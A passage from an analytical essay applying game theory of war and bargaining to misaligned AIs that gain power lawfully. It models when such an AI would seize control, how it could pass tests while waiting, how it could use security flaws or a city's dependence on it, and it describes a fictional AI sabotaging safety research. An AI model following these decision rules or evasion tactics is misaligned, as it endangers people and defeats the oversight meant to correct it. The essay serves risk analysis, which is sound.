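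These examples treat human action as a war, but an early crackdown might only mean cancelling a contract. If switching the AI off would destroy 2% of the pot, humans who make the offers should switch it off when they expect its chance of winning to rise from 10% to more than about 13%. If growing dependence on the AI delays a crackdown while the AI gains strength, humans may find that acting was worthwhile only earlier, when it seemed unnecessary.

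An AI that sees a crackdown coming may act first. Suppose it would have a 50% chance of winning if it struck first, but only 20% if humans did, and that war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. The AI then needs a share of at least 0.40 to hold back, and humans need at least 0.64. These add up to more than 1, so no division gives both sides enough to hold back. Powell shows that this happens whenever the advantage of striking first exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction war destroys. Here the threshold is 25 percentage points and the advantage is 30. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise his reasoning: a side that doesn't strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. Shutting down an AI could easily cause such a shift, since a system that loses its computers can't do much afterwards.

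Secrecy makes preventive action more likely. The *Political Violence at a Glance* post discusses research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than ordinary economic growth. The threat of attack deters investment that rivals can see, but if they can't see it, they may attack on suspicion alone. An AI that turned its shares into robots and stockpiles would be making such an investment, so reliable audits could protect a peaceful AI as well as its owners.

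Even if an AI never grew stronger, the expense of deterring it could lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would cost so much that it would drive America to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell models this worry by having both sides spend part of their resources on defence every year. If they are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever fighting would destroy less than the two of them spend on defence. For example, if humans spent 3% of output on inspectors and spare capacity, the AI spent 2% on guards, and a fight would destroy only 4%, at least one side would prefer war.

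The model assumes that whoever wins keeps the pot for good. This may overstate what humans gain by winning, because after shutting down one AI they might build another that grows in the same way. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting removes the commitment problem that caused it. If the investors replaced the freight system with a newer one every ten years, they would have to win the same contest each time. Preventive action is worth much less if people don't change how they build and use AI afterwards.

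Humanity may also not make the choice as a single actor. Powell describes a government that goes to war because victory would help it stay in office. For instance, under peace a party might keep 90% of the pot if it wins the next election and get nothing if it loses. With an even chance of winning, it expects 45% of the pot. A crackdown that has a 90% chance of success, destroys 20% of the pot and raises the party's re-election chance to 80% would increase that to about 58%. The party would choose the crackdown even though the country would do better without one. Goldstein adds that leaders might use AIs as scapegoats for lost jobs.

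### Conceding a little at a time

In Powell's model, preventive war requires a large, sudden shift in power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that growth over decades can have a different result. In his model of two states dividing territory, one state proposes a new division each year, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Territory brings military strength, so a state that gives some up this year is weaker next year. Fearon proves that the weaker state still doesn't fight over the first piece of territory, provided that small changes in territory bring only small changes in the chance of winning.

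Suppose the AI makes the proposals and its chance of winning a war always equals its share of the pot. Humans would lose the equivalent of one full year's pot in a war, and each year again counts 0.9 times as much as the year before. Delaying the war by a year therefore saves humans a tenth of a year's pot, which is exactly what they lose by permanently giving up one percentage point. So humans are barely willing to accept the loss of one point, and a year later they face the same choice from a slightly weaker position. An AI that began with 10% would own everything after about 90 years. If humans would lose three years' pot in a war, the AI would take three points a year and own everything after about 30 years.

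Fearon compares this to "salami tactics", in which one side takes slices too thin to be worth fighting over. The AI neither stops nor attacks, but renegotiates the rules through a series of peaceful agreements until humans hold little. Nobody in the model makes a mistake. Humans concede each year because conceding is no worse for them than war, and the AI never needs to attack because the possibility of an attack is enough to win concessions.

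This process can also stop. If each extra percentage point of the pot added only half a point to the AI's chance of winning, and equal shares gave equal chances, an AI that held 10% would have a 30% chance, more than its share suggests. With the same war cost of one year's pot, it would hold about 47% after ten years and then approach but never pass 70%. Fearon associates this stable balance with conditions that favour defence. Where small gains bring large military advantages, the side that starts ahead tends to eliminate the other. That would favour humans against a small AI, unless the AI could turn a small share of resources into much more force than people could.

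Whether humans end up with 30% or nothing therefore depends partly on how easily the AI can turn wealth into force. Rules that keep the AI from controlling weapons, power stations and chip factories would make its chance of winning depend less on its wealth. The rules might not stop the concessions, but they could determine how much humans have left when the concessions end.

In Fearon's model, war again becomes possible when one state's strength jumps, for instance because it captures the mountain pass that protects its neighbour. A jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this result depends partly on how Fearon models the losses from war, which become negligible for very patient states. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of everything, and the side losing strength can make the offers, only a large jump guarantees a war.

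Goldstein identifies several ways AI could bring sudden shifts in power, like the capture of a mountain pass. Researchers have found that AI models sometimes gain an ability suddenly as developers train them with more computing power, and an AI that improved itself could strengthen very quickly. He also thinks humans and AIs would find it hard to compromise over self-improvement, since allowing an AI to improve a little would also let it become a little more powerful. This is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because Fearon showed that two sides can bargain peacefully over small amounts of power.

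An off-switch is a harder case because it either works or it doesn't, so humans and the AI can't split it. Powell shows that two sides can still make a deal over something indivisible. Instead of fighting, they could draw lots, with the same odds as the war and none of the damage. But an AI that lost the draw would have to hand over the one thing that lets humans enforce every other agreement, and it would still be strong enough to refuse.

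### Satisfied and dissatisfied powers

According to power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, war is most likely when a challenger dissatisfied with the existing order catches up with the dominant state. A satisfied challenger can overtake it peacefully. Goldstein mentions the theory as a reason to hope that trade would help, because a rising power that profits from trade has less reason to demand new terms.

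Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on relations between great powers since the nineteenth century. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one state overtook another, and in none of the ten without an overtaking. The pattern is striking, but twenty cases are very few. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino, in *Lost in Transition* (2009), concluded that such transitions were rare, mostly peaceful, and more often the result of wars than their cause.

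The best-known peaceful transition also resembles Fearon's model. As the United States overtook Britain, Britain accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, gave up its right to share control of a Central American canal in 1901, and lost most of a dispute over the Alaskan border in 1903. It made these concessions to a country that shared its language and bought its goods, while Germany was building a fleet much closer to home. Britain survived comfortably, so repeated concessions don't have to end in ruin. But the United States never wanted Britain itself, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal might want everything humans have.

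Fearon's 1996 paper defines a dissatisfied state more precisely, as one that would rather fight now than live with the present division forever. By this definition, an AI can be satisfied this year and dissatisfied in ten years, even if its goals stay the same, because its chance of winning has risen. Trade could therefore keep an AI satisfied for a while without making it safe to let it grow more powerful.

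The satiable AI from the earlier examples is the exception. With 10% of the world, it would stay satisfied until its chance of winning exceeded about 92%. For most of its rise, its promises would be believable without enforcement because it would gain nothing by breaking them. But an AI with unlimited ambitions would also claim to be satiable. This combines Fearon's two obstacles, because humans can trust the deal only if they know what the AI wants, and the AIs they most need to identify have the strongest reason to lie.

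### Making promises believable

For a settlement to last, humans have to promise not to shut down or rob an AI that obeys the law, and the AI has to promise not to demand everything once it is stronger. Most proposals focus on the human promise, but Powell's example depends on the AI's promise.

The economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would clearly help with the human promise, and the trade they allow might also make war more damaging. The earlier table suggests that if trade raised the damage from war from 20% to 40% and humans still set the terms, the AI's chance of winning could rise from 10% to 85% in a year before humans preferred to attack. If the AI set the terms, the same increase in damage would raise the limit on its chance of winning only from 14% to 18.5%. Economic rights are therefore much more useful while humans keep enough bargaining power to benefit from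 peace.

In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider agreements with misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over reliably. Such an AI might reveal its goals or do honest safety research in return for a later payment. It has reason to agree if a revolt would probably fail and it expects its makers to replace it soon with an AI that has different goals. It also has reason to doubt that anyone will pay. An independent foundation could reduce that doubt by holding money for the AI under a charter that the company couldn't change, and paying once investigators had confirmed that the AI kept its side of the deal.

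The share of resources that humans must offer an AI to prevent a seizure depends on trust as well as on how much the AI wants. The satiable AI described earlier would be half satisfied with 1% of the world's resources. It would get 90% if it seized power successfully, and nothing if it failed or obeyed without a deal. The table shows the smallest share that it would prefer to attempting a seizure.

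| AI's chance of winning | Payment needed if the AI is sure of getting it | Payment needed if the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.05% of the world's resources | about 0.11% |
| 25% | about 0.33% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 1% | 90% |

Suppose an AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will keep a promise to it. While the AI is weak, humans must promise it roughly twice as much to deter it from seizing power as they would if it fully trusted them. Once it has an even chance of winning, they must promise it as much as it would gain by conquest. It would therefore be worth starting early to build a reputation for paying AIs as agreed, while doing so takes few resources.

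Most foundations could not afford even the smallest of these sums. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so 0.11% is about $120 billion a year. An AI with a 5% chance of winning that needed only a millionth of the world's resources to be half satisfied would accept about $12 million a year, even if it only half trusted the offer. A linear AI in the same position would want 9% of the world's resources. Private deals are therefore plausible only with AIs that would be satisfied with modest resources.

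Capping the growth of AI capabilities, another of Goldstein's proposals, would make the AI's promise less necessary. If the AI's chance of winning a war could rise by only a few percentage points a year, humans would have less reason to attack before it grew too strong. The two sides might even negotiate the cap, with the AI giving up some growth in return for safety, as a state might abandon a weapons programme to reassure its neighbours. But the cap would have to cover every developer, and it wouldn't stop an AI from gaining power by winning contracts. The freight system could become far more dangerous over ten years without becoming more capable. Slow growth could also lead humans to give up control in Fearon's slices, so a cap could prevent a war without preserving human control.

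Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing states or in a democratic state of their own. He cites the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another. That evidence comes from human voters, who fear for their own and their children's lives, and it may not apply to AIs that can restore themselves from a backup.

Votes are also a form of power. Powell discusses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of the spread of voting rights as a solution to a commitment problem. A frightened elite can promise the poor higher spending, but it will be tempted to stop once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise hard to break. Giving AIs the vote would bind humans in the same way, but it wouldn't bind the AIs, which are the side expected to grow stronger. Under majority rule, AIs would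 also gain control once they held more than half the votes, and they could reach that point by copying themselves. A fixed number of seats for AIs, with a human veto over any change to that number, would prevent this only while the AIs respected the constitution.

Some of Goldstein's other suggestions aim to limit a war if one began. When two human armies fight, each can spare the other's cities and hope for the same in return. Goldstein expects few such limits between humans and AIs, which may have no cities or civilians. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by limiting itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Goldstein would therefore give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps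 in Antarctica, or publish a list matching each human city to a cluster of AI computers, so that both sides knew what they would lose by attacking. The effect on peace is less clear than he suggests, because making war less destructive narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to it.

### How quickly a settlement could be arranged

A few wealthy people could set aside money for an AI within a month. Giving it legal rights that later governments would find hard to reverse, or safely giving it the means to defend itself, would require legislatures and probably treaties. Britain took 86 years, from 1832 to 1918, to extend the vote from a small minority to all adult men, and no side in that bargain could increase its numbers as quickly as an AI that can copy itself. If an AI's strength rose sharply within a year, people would probably have time to make only small offers. These might satisfy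 an AI with modest goals, but not one that could expect to win most of the world.

A misaligned AI could also make a deal with other misaligned AIs instead of with humans, promising each a share of what they took together. Humans have the clear advantage of offering contracts that courts already enforce, whereas conspirators have to trust partners who are planning to break their other promises. A single AI that preferred the human offer could also expose the rest. But the conspirators could arrange for each to control something the others needed after the takeover, so that none had to rely on goodwill. They could also offer much larger shares than any human government is likely to approve.

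While an AI is weak, it would settle for a small concession, but few voters would see why they should make one. Once it is strong enough to frighten them, it would demand more, and any power they hand over quickly may be enough to let it win. They might then prefer to concede a little each year. The freight system would gain the right to own shares, then the right to vote them, without anyone having decided how far the concessions should go.

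## When a treacherous turn would come

In Saklakov's model, success is certain and the loss from fighting is fixed, so an AI that would gain from confronting its overseers should do it at once, and one that wouldn't gain today never will. He adds in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made an attempt more likely to succeed. Waiting can have that effect when an AI lawfully gains more money, machines and allies each year.

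### The value of one more year

Suppose victory is worth V to the AI, and an attempt today would succeed with probability p. Failure is worth nothing, so attacking now is worth pV. If the AI waits a year instead, it collects a year of lawful income, y, and its chance of success rises by p′, which is worth p′V. But it may lose its position during the year, with probability h, and any victory comes a year later, which makes it worth less by the discount rate, r. Together these two losses take about (h + r)pV from the value of the attempt. The AI should therefore wait while

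p′V + y > (h + r)pV

The rule is exact for very short waits and a good approximation for a year.

If victory brings the AI one unit of value a year forever, its total value V is 20 at a 5% discount rate. If the chance of success p is 20%, attacking now is worth 4. With a 10% yearly hazard of losing the opportunity to attack, waiting a year reduces that value by about 15%, or 0.6. A lawful income of 0.1 makes up part of the loss, and a higher p has to make up the other 0.5. Each percentage point of p is worth 0.2, so the AI waits only while p rises by more than 2.5 points a year. With a 30% hazard, the loss from waiting is 1.4, and p has to rise by more than 6.5 points a year.

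| Yearly hazard | Gain needed if p is 5% | Gain needed if p is 20% | Gain needed if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 0.25 points | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 30% | 1.25 points | 6.5 points | 17 points |

As an AI's probability of successfully seizing power rises, it becomes less willing to wait, because it would lose more if it missed the opportunity to try. That probability also can't keep rising indefinitely, since it can't exceed 100%.

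The rule accounts for only the next step, so it can mislead when a big improvement is further off. An AI with a 10% chance of winning might gain nothing for two years and then receive a fleet of robots that raises the chance to 60%. Even with a 10% hazard, waiting for the robots is worth more than 8, compared with 2 for attacking now.

When the odds of victory stop rising, the rule becomes y > (h + r)pV, the condition derived earlier for staying lawful permanently. If the odds are falling, the AI has to check that condition separately, because falling odds are no reason to attack if obeying is worth more than attacking now.

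Patience makes an AI more willing to attack, but it can also delay the attack if the AI's odds can improve. Saklakov's model includes only the first effect. If fighting carries no penalty and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, an AI in that model confronts its overseers when it values the next step's reward at more than about 91% of this step's. The second effect appears when the odds can change. At a discount rate of 5%, the AI with a 20% chance of success and a 10% hazard would wait only if its chance rose by at least 2.5 points a year. At a discount rate of 1%, a rise of 2.1 points a year would be enough.

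*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a similar choice, that of a state deciding when to use a secret way into a rival's computers. Using it may reveal it, but if the state waits, the rival may find and close it anyway. In the paper's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year. If an unused entry point has only a 10% chance of surviving until next year, the state should use it whatever the roll. If it is certain to survive, the state should wait for a four or higher. Axelrod and Iliev compare the problem to running a double agent, who is worth saving for an important deception, but not for so long that the enemy finds him out.

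An AI that knew of a flaw in its data centre's security would face the same choice between using it now and saving it. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers, so a well-hidden flaw could be worth saving. That figure predates AI systems that search code for flaws, which may considerably shorten the time an AI could wait. The die also represents changing conditions, which the simple rule leaves out. An AI whose assets last could hold back in ordinary years and attack during a war or a blackout, when its odds are briefly much better.

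### Early attempts, late attempts and none

An AI that is about to lose its position has reason to try to seize power early. Suppose its owners will replace it in a week, and it has a 1% chance of seizing power. The attempt has an expected value of 0.2, while a last week of lawful work is worth about 0.002. If failure is no worse than replacement and the AI has no objection to the methods, it should make the attempt even though it will almost certainly fail. The AI has this incentive when its risk of removal is high, its lawful income is low, and it can hope for nothing after removal. Sotala describes desperate AIs that reason in much the same way.

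Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI that meets most of these conditions but doesn't attack. In 2028, a laboratory uses a misaligned system called CoCo-Q, which wants to seize power but knows it isn't capable enough. It finds several security holes in its data centre, but none is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. So it does most of what people ask and quietly sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals. Its misaligned successor, CoCo-R, enters service that December, and an AI takeover eventually follows.

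CoCo-Q's restraint makes sense if its successor might achieve its goals. Suppose the successor has a 30% chance of taking over and a 10% chance of sharing the older AI's goals. Together these give the older AI a 3% chance of getting what it wants, three times its chance if it gambles on taking over itself. A failed gamble would also probably alert the laboratory and ruin the successor's chances. Redwood Research doubts that most early AIs could count on a successor in this way. Two misaligned systems may want quite different things, and an AI that tried to pass on its goals would have to do so in secret, when its own makers had failed to give it the goals they intended even while working openly. An AI that wants power for itself in particular would gain nothing from a successor's takeover.

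An AI tries to seize power late when its position is fairly safe and its odds of success improve for years before levelling off. The table shows the case of an AI with a 5% hazard and a lawful income of 0.1.

| Year | Chance of success | Expected gain over the next year | Gain needed to keep waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 4 points | 0 points | Wait |
| 5 | 20% | 8 points | 1.5 points | Wait |
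| 7 | 37% | 8 points | 3.2 points | Wait |
| 9 | 51% | 5 points | 4.6 points | Wait |
| 10 | 56% | 3 points | 5.1 points | Attack |

The AI attacks in year 10 even though its owners have done nothing new to provoke it. It is still getting stronger, and the only change is that its gains have slowed.

An AI that is both satisfied and secure might never try to seize power. Satisfaction alone isn't enough. On the path in the table, even an AI with a lawful income of 0.9 a year would attack once its gains slowed enough, because it has a 5% chance each year of losing its position. Chance can also prevent an attack, since at that rate about four in ten of the AIs that would have attacked in year 10 lose their positions before then.

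Replacing AIs more often removes, before they become strong, many that are waiting to seize power, but it also gives the rest a reason to attack early. Most of those early attempts would fail.

### An edge that may not last

An AI might also hurry because it expects its odds of success to fall. A commenter on Barnett's outline argued that this is the normal situation for misaligned AIs. Humans hold most wealth and power today. If they could align AIs reliably, they would have AIs as good as any misaligned one and would probably keep what they hold. Powerful AI would also speed up alignment research. So a misaligned AI that got well ahead of humans might suspect that it had to use its lead quickly, before they caught up. The commenter thought a sudden shift of this kind could turn violent, since it would leave little time for a settlement and surprise helps an attacker.

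Suppose an AI faces no hazard and has a 20% chance of winning now, but expects only a 10% chance in a year, when a better-aligned rival will be running. Attacking now is worth 4, and attacking next year is worth about half as much. If its lawful income is 0.1 a year, obeying for its lifetime is worth only 2, so it attacks now. If its income is 0.3, obeying is worth 6, so it does not attack. With a 10% yearly hazard, obeying at that same income is worth only 2, so it attacks now. An approaching decline in an AI's chance of winning is dangerous mainly when its lawful position is poor or insecure.

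Barnett replied that the argument assumes misaligned AIs will act as one group against an alliance of humans and aligned AIs. He expects many people, companies and AIs to compete, with no clear division between the aligned and the misaligned. He argued for including AIs in the legal system partly because excluding them might unite them around shared grievances.

His reply bears on an attack's chance of success, which is small for a lone AI among strong rivals. It does much less to address the AI's reason to act soon. Like CoCo-Q, a single AI can expect its makers to replace it whether or not other AIs are on its side. The commenter made the same point, writing that AIs may be unwilling to wait for rights if replacement is near. He also doubted that governments would leave AIs alone if they came to own more than 95% of capital within a few years without any political role. Barnett then agreed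 that this was a real problem, and said he found most other arguments for expecting a sudden, violent takeover significantly weaker.

### Whether a failed attempt would come first

*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* defines a warning shot as an event that changes how a substantial fraction of key actors, such as governments and AI researchers, see the danger. The most obvious candidate is a failed takeover attempt.

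In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligences give no warning shots, because an AI able to kill everyone doesn't make clumsy mistakes that let people switch it off at the last second. A visible disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker AI.

Another argument for the same conclusion, from a forum debate, distinguishes between the abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would work. If AIs learn to deceive and to judge their chances before they are able to take over, then none will try until it is likely to succeed, even if all three abilities grow slowly. One participant compared this to a mutiny, which usually surprises the captain because the crew keep quiet until enough of them have lost faith in him.

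An AI that follows the waiting rule attacks once another year of waiting would lose it more than it would gain, which can be well before it is sure to win. With a 30% hazard, an AI that has a lawful income of 0.1 and whose chance of winning rises ten points a year attacks when that chance reaches about 30%, so most such attempts fail. With a 10% hazard it attacks at about 70%. With a 1% hazard it waits until it is almost certain to win. An AI that gained fifty points a year would wait for near-certainty even at a 30% hazard. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about AIs that improve very fast or have little to fear from humans, and probably wrong about AIs that improve slowly while their makers replace them every year.

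*Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to think that the second kind of world is now more likely than early writers assumed. Developers keep changing their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an AI can't count on keeping its goals. AI abilities are uneven, so an AI could be excellent at hacking but poor at judging its chances of success. Progress may also be slow or stall. By contrast, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* gives only about 5% credence to a scenario in which an AI with little to gain from waiting gambles on a 1% chance of success, gets part of the way and fails.

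Smaller offences might come before any attempt at takeover. One forum participant expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert, and expected these incidents to get enough publicity that most people would see a serious problem. This seems more likely than a single dramatic failure, since an AI could steal without believing it could take over the world.

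People would still have to draw the right lesson. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who was reacting to the strange and hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. He said that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one person sees a warning where another sees a minor, easily patched bug. People have drawn both conclusions from the break-ins that AI agents committed during tests in 2026.

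*Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an event must meet several criteria to produce an effective response, including being likely to happen at all and happening early enough to be useful. The essay applies these criteria to pandemics caused by AI, military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

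A failed takeover leaves people enough time to act only if it comes early. A week-old AI that tried with a 1% chance of success would give them years to respond, but they could easily dismiss so hopeless an attempt. If the freight system tried and failed in year 10, that would convince nearly everyone of the danger, but by then the country would depend on the system for its food. Other AIs would also learn from the failure, including which method not to try. If the government responded by threatening all of them with shutdown, waiting would become riskier for them, and some that had been content to wait might attack.

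### What a clean record proves

The freight system broke no law for ten years. An AI content with its lawful influence would have behaved this way, but so would one waiting for a chance to seize power. Because the record is equally likely in both cases, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of an AI that writes software. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned, runs it through 1,000 tests, and will use it 10,000 times if it passes them all. If a misaligned AI would plant a security flaw in a random 1% of its tasks, a clean record reduces the probability that the AI is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned AI knows which tasks are tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, a clean record leaves the probability at 50%.

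Tests work better when the AI can't distinguish them from real work. Suppose a misaligned AI faces about 1,000 such tests and then 10,000 real tasks, and being rejected is no worse for it than behaving well. Its best plan is to plant a flaw in about one task in a thousand. That gives it a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it will plant about ten flaws in real use. A clean record would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%. The tests catch most misaligned AIs and make the rest behave well nearly all the time.

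This breaks down if real use sometimes contains a sign that no test could contain. An AI that expects such a sign can behave perfectly until it appears, and Kovařík and colleagues find that adding more tests then makes no difference. For an AI that accumulates influence lawfully, the sign could be its own strength. The freight system can wait until a revolt would succeed, without working out whether any given order is an inspector's trick. A revolt would plainly fail in year three. It could succeed once the country has no other way to move its food, and an inspector can't fake that dependence the way they could fake an unlocked server.

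An AI's peaceful behavior is evidence that it is harmless only in years when an attack had a real chance of succeeding. One forum participant argued that if an AI really could start and win a war and did nothing nasty, there would be a fairly good chance that it was harmless. Suppose there is a 50% probability that an AI is waiting to seize power, and that such an AI, with a 30% chance of winning, would attack in any given year with 40% probability. Three quiet years at that strength would lower the probability that it is waiting to about 18%. Seven earlier years in which it had no chance of winning would not change the estimate. However, the 40% is a guess, and an AI whose odds were rising fast would wait through all three years. The participant also accepted that people would be collecting this evidence while facing a real chance of dying.

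Kovařík and colleagues point out that an AI may have ways to serve its own ends that evaluators can't distinguish from honest work, so its record can look cleaner than it is. If the freight system advised a ministry to inspect fewer depots, its file would show ordinary cost-cutting, even if the advice served the system's own ends.

Owners could distinguish a contented AI from a waiting one by making offers that only the waiting one would dislike. Suppose they propose to move the trucks' emergency controls to an independent agency, in return for a contract that makes the system's post more secure, and this would cut its chance of a successful revolt from 20% to 2%. A contented AI would lose nothing it cares about, but a waiting AI would lose up to 3.6 units of value, or 36 years of lawful income at 0.1 a year, and should resist unless the contract is worth more to it than that. It may still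 accept to avoid suspicion, but it would then have given up most of its chance, so the owners would gain from either answer. They would need to make such offers routinely and early, since a system that already had a 56% chance of winning might respond by attacking.

Researchers could also look inside the AI instead of watching what it does. Kovařík and colleagues think this may be harder to fool than ordinary tests, though a capable AI might know about the inspection and try to defeat it. Audits that look for a shift from financial assets into machines and stockpiles would also catch some preparation. None of these methods would expose the kind of AI Bostrom describes, which has no plan yet and would think of one only when it became more capable.

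### When humans can no longer prevent it

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters for people trying to reduce the risk is the point of no return, after which they can no longer reduce it significantly. That point could come years before an AI rules anything. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends focusing on the time when people can still act rather than the time of the disaster.

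Kokotajlo gives three examples in which it is already too late although no AI is in control. In one, a laboratory has locked up a superhuman AI that nobody can align, and competitors are about to build and release their own. In another, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In the third, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development or keeping AIs out of positions of power.

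This last example is close to lawful accumulation and can occur without any illegal act. It works through users' affection as well as money. OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, but brought the old model back for paying customers after many users complained.

In the freight example, the two dates are five years apart. Suppose, as before, that the government would lose 1,000 units in a takeover. Because the system's record is clean, ministers keep their estimate of the chance of a takeover at 10%, so they would switch the system off only if a shutdown would lose them less than 100 units. As other carriers close, the loss from a shutdown grows by 20 units a year and reaches 100 in year 5. On the path in the earlier table, the system attacks in year 10. Until then the government could still switch it off, but from year 5 the evidence it has gives it no good reason to.

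Once nobody is willing to switch the system off, its hazard falls, so it waits longer. If the hazard drops from 5% to 1%, the gain it needs to justify waiting in year 10 falls from 5.1 points to 2.9. It expects to gain 3 points, so it waits at least another year. Growing dependence can thus make the point of no return come earlier and the visible turn come later.

The date also depends on the remedy. In year 6 the government could still pay for rival carriers, which might take three years to build and would make a shutdown feasible again. But if the AI expected the rivals to cut its chance of winning sharply, it would have reason to attack at once, with a 28% chance of success instead of the 56% it would have had in year 10 without them. If the government had started the same programme in year 2, the AI's chance would have been 5%.

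Political will can recover too, for instance after a scandal, so a date that looks final may not be. Kokotajlo says people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. Such dates would pass with the same closed carriers and reluctant ministers whether the AI was content with its lawful influence or waiting to seize power. After that, the public's safety would depend on the AI remaining content.

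## How costly a late turn would be, and to whom

If the AI turned to force, it would risk its lawful position and whatever resources it spent on the attempt. People alive at the time could lose their lives, homes and livelihoods. If the attempt succeeded, they and everyone born later could also permanently lose control of the future. When pessimists say a late seizure would involve little loss, they usually mean loss to the AI, not to humans.

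As an AI gains influence lawfully, its chance of seizing power by force can grow, but so does what it would lose by failing, so its expected loss from an attempt can fall or rise. If it has a 20% chance of success and a lawful position worth 20, its expected loss is 16. If its chance of success grows to 56%, its expected loss falls to about 13 if its position has grown to 30, but rises to 22 if its position has grown to 50.

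Even when the AI would lose less by seizing power, it may not kill fewer people. One AI might take power by sending a few false orders to an army that already obeys it, and another by starting an epidemic. Both methods could involve little loss for the AI, because human deaths don't set it back unless it cares about people or needs them.

### Violence during the seizure

An AI that seized power from inside a government would be staging something like a coup. In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved deaths. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. An AI that broke out of a data centre in its first year would be more like the enlisted men, because it would have to frighten or defeat people who aren't used to obeying it. An AI with ten years of promotions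 might relay the army's orders and run its supplies, which would make it more like a general.

De Bruin found that coups against military regimes were less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. She argues that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed, are more sensitive to the damage that suppressing one by force would do, and tend to fare better afterwards, so they have less reason to cling to power. By the same reasoning, people facing an AI would be less likely to fight if they could see that resistance was hopeless and expected a decent life after losing. But they might not know their odds if the AI had hidden its strength, and they would have no earlier AI takeover from which to judge how they would be treated.

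De Bruin found that rulers who counterbalanced their armies, for example with a separate presidential guard, did not face bloodier coups than rulers who didn't. This offers some reassurance that dividing important posts among rival AIs would not turn a quick coup into a civil war.

But human plotters usually want to govern the population they take over, and they need its taxes and soldiers. An AI with enough robots might need neither, so wars of conquest are relevant too. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Downes argues that states attack civilians mainly because they become desperate in long wars of attrition or because they want to annex the land.

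An AI that seized power late would be less likely to target civilians out of desperation, because an AI that wins in a day has no time to become desperate. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that quick, decisive victories over much weaker opponents let democracies win the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq without targeting civilians on purpose, though civilians died in both. Those democracies also had norms against targeting civilians, which a misaligned AI might not have.

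The second reason could remain however strong the AI became. An AI that wanted farmland for data centres and solar panels would have the same motive as a state that annexes territory, and more power would make it easier to act on. Chae, in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, calls military capacity a double-edged sword because weak armies kill civilians out of desperation and imprecision, while strong armies find it easier to kill wherever killing serves the government's purpose. A late turn should therefore be less violent than an early one if the AI gains nothing from killing people, but it may be worse if the AI does gain from it.

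### What dependence adds

By year ten, the AI running the freight system could starve a city by halting deliveries. This might prevent fighting, because a government aware of the threat would probably give in. But if the government resisted anyway, or the AI misjudged how it would respond, people would begin to run out of food within days. Ten years earlier, other carriers would have delivered the food instead.

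*John Clark Levin's Shortform* describes a similar pattern in pandemics and genocides, where deaths can rise very suddenly once defences fail. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can shield its civilians until the enemy defeats it. Levin lists hospitals, power grids, armies and supply chains among the defences that would matter against a hostile AI. An AI that gained influence lawfully could come to control all four. It could then switch them off without having to overwhelm them, so deaths might rise suddenly at the very start of a conflict.

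The harm would also fall unevenly. A farming family that grows most of its own food could survive the loss of automated freight much more easily than a family in a large city. The countries that had handed the most work to AI, mostly rich ones, would lose the most people.

Recovery would be harder too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, even if people survive and prosper. The paper stresses that a terrible disaster is not automatically permanent. People live in many different places and can adapt, so anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why they could neither survive nor recover.

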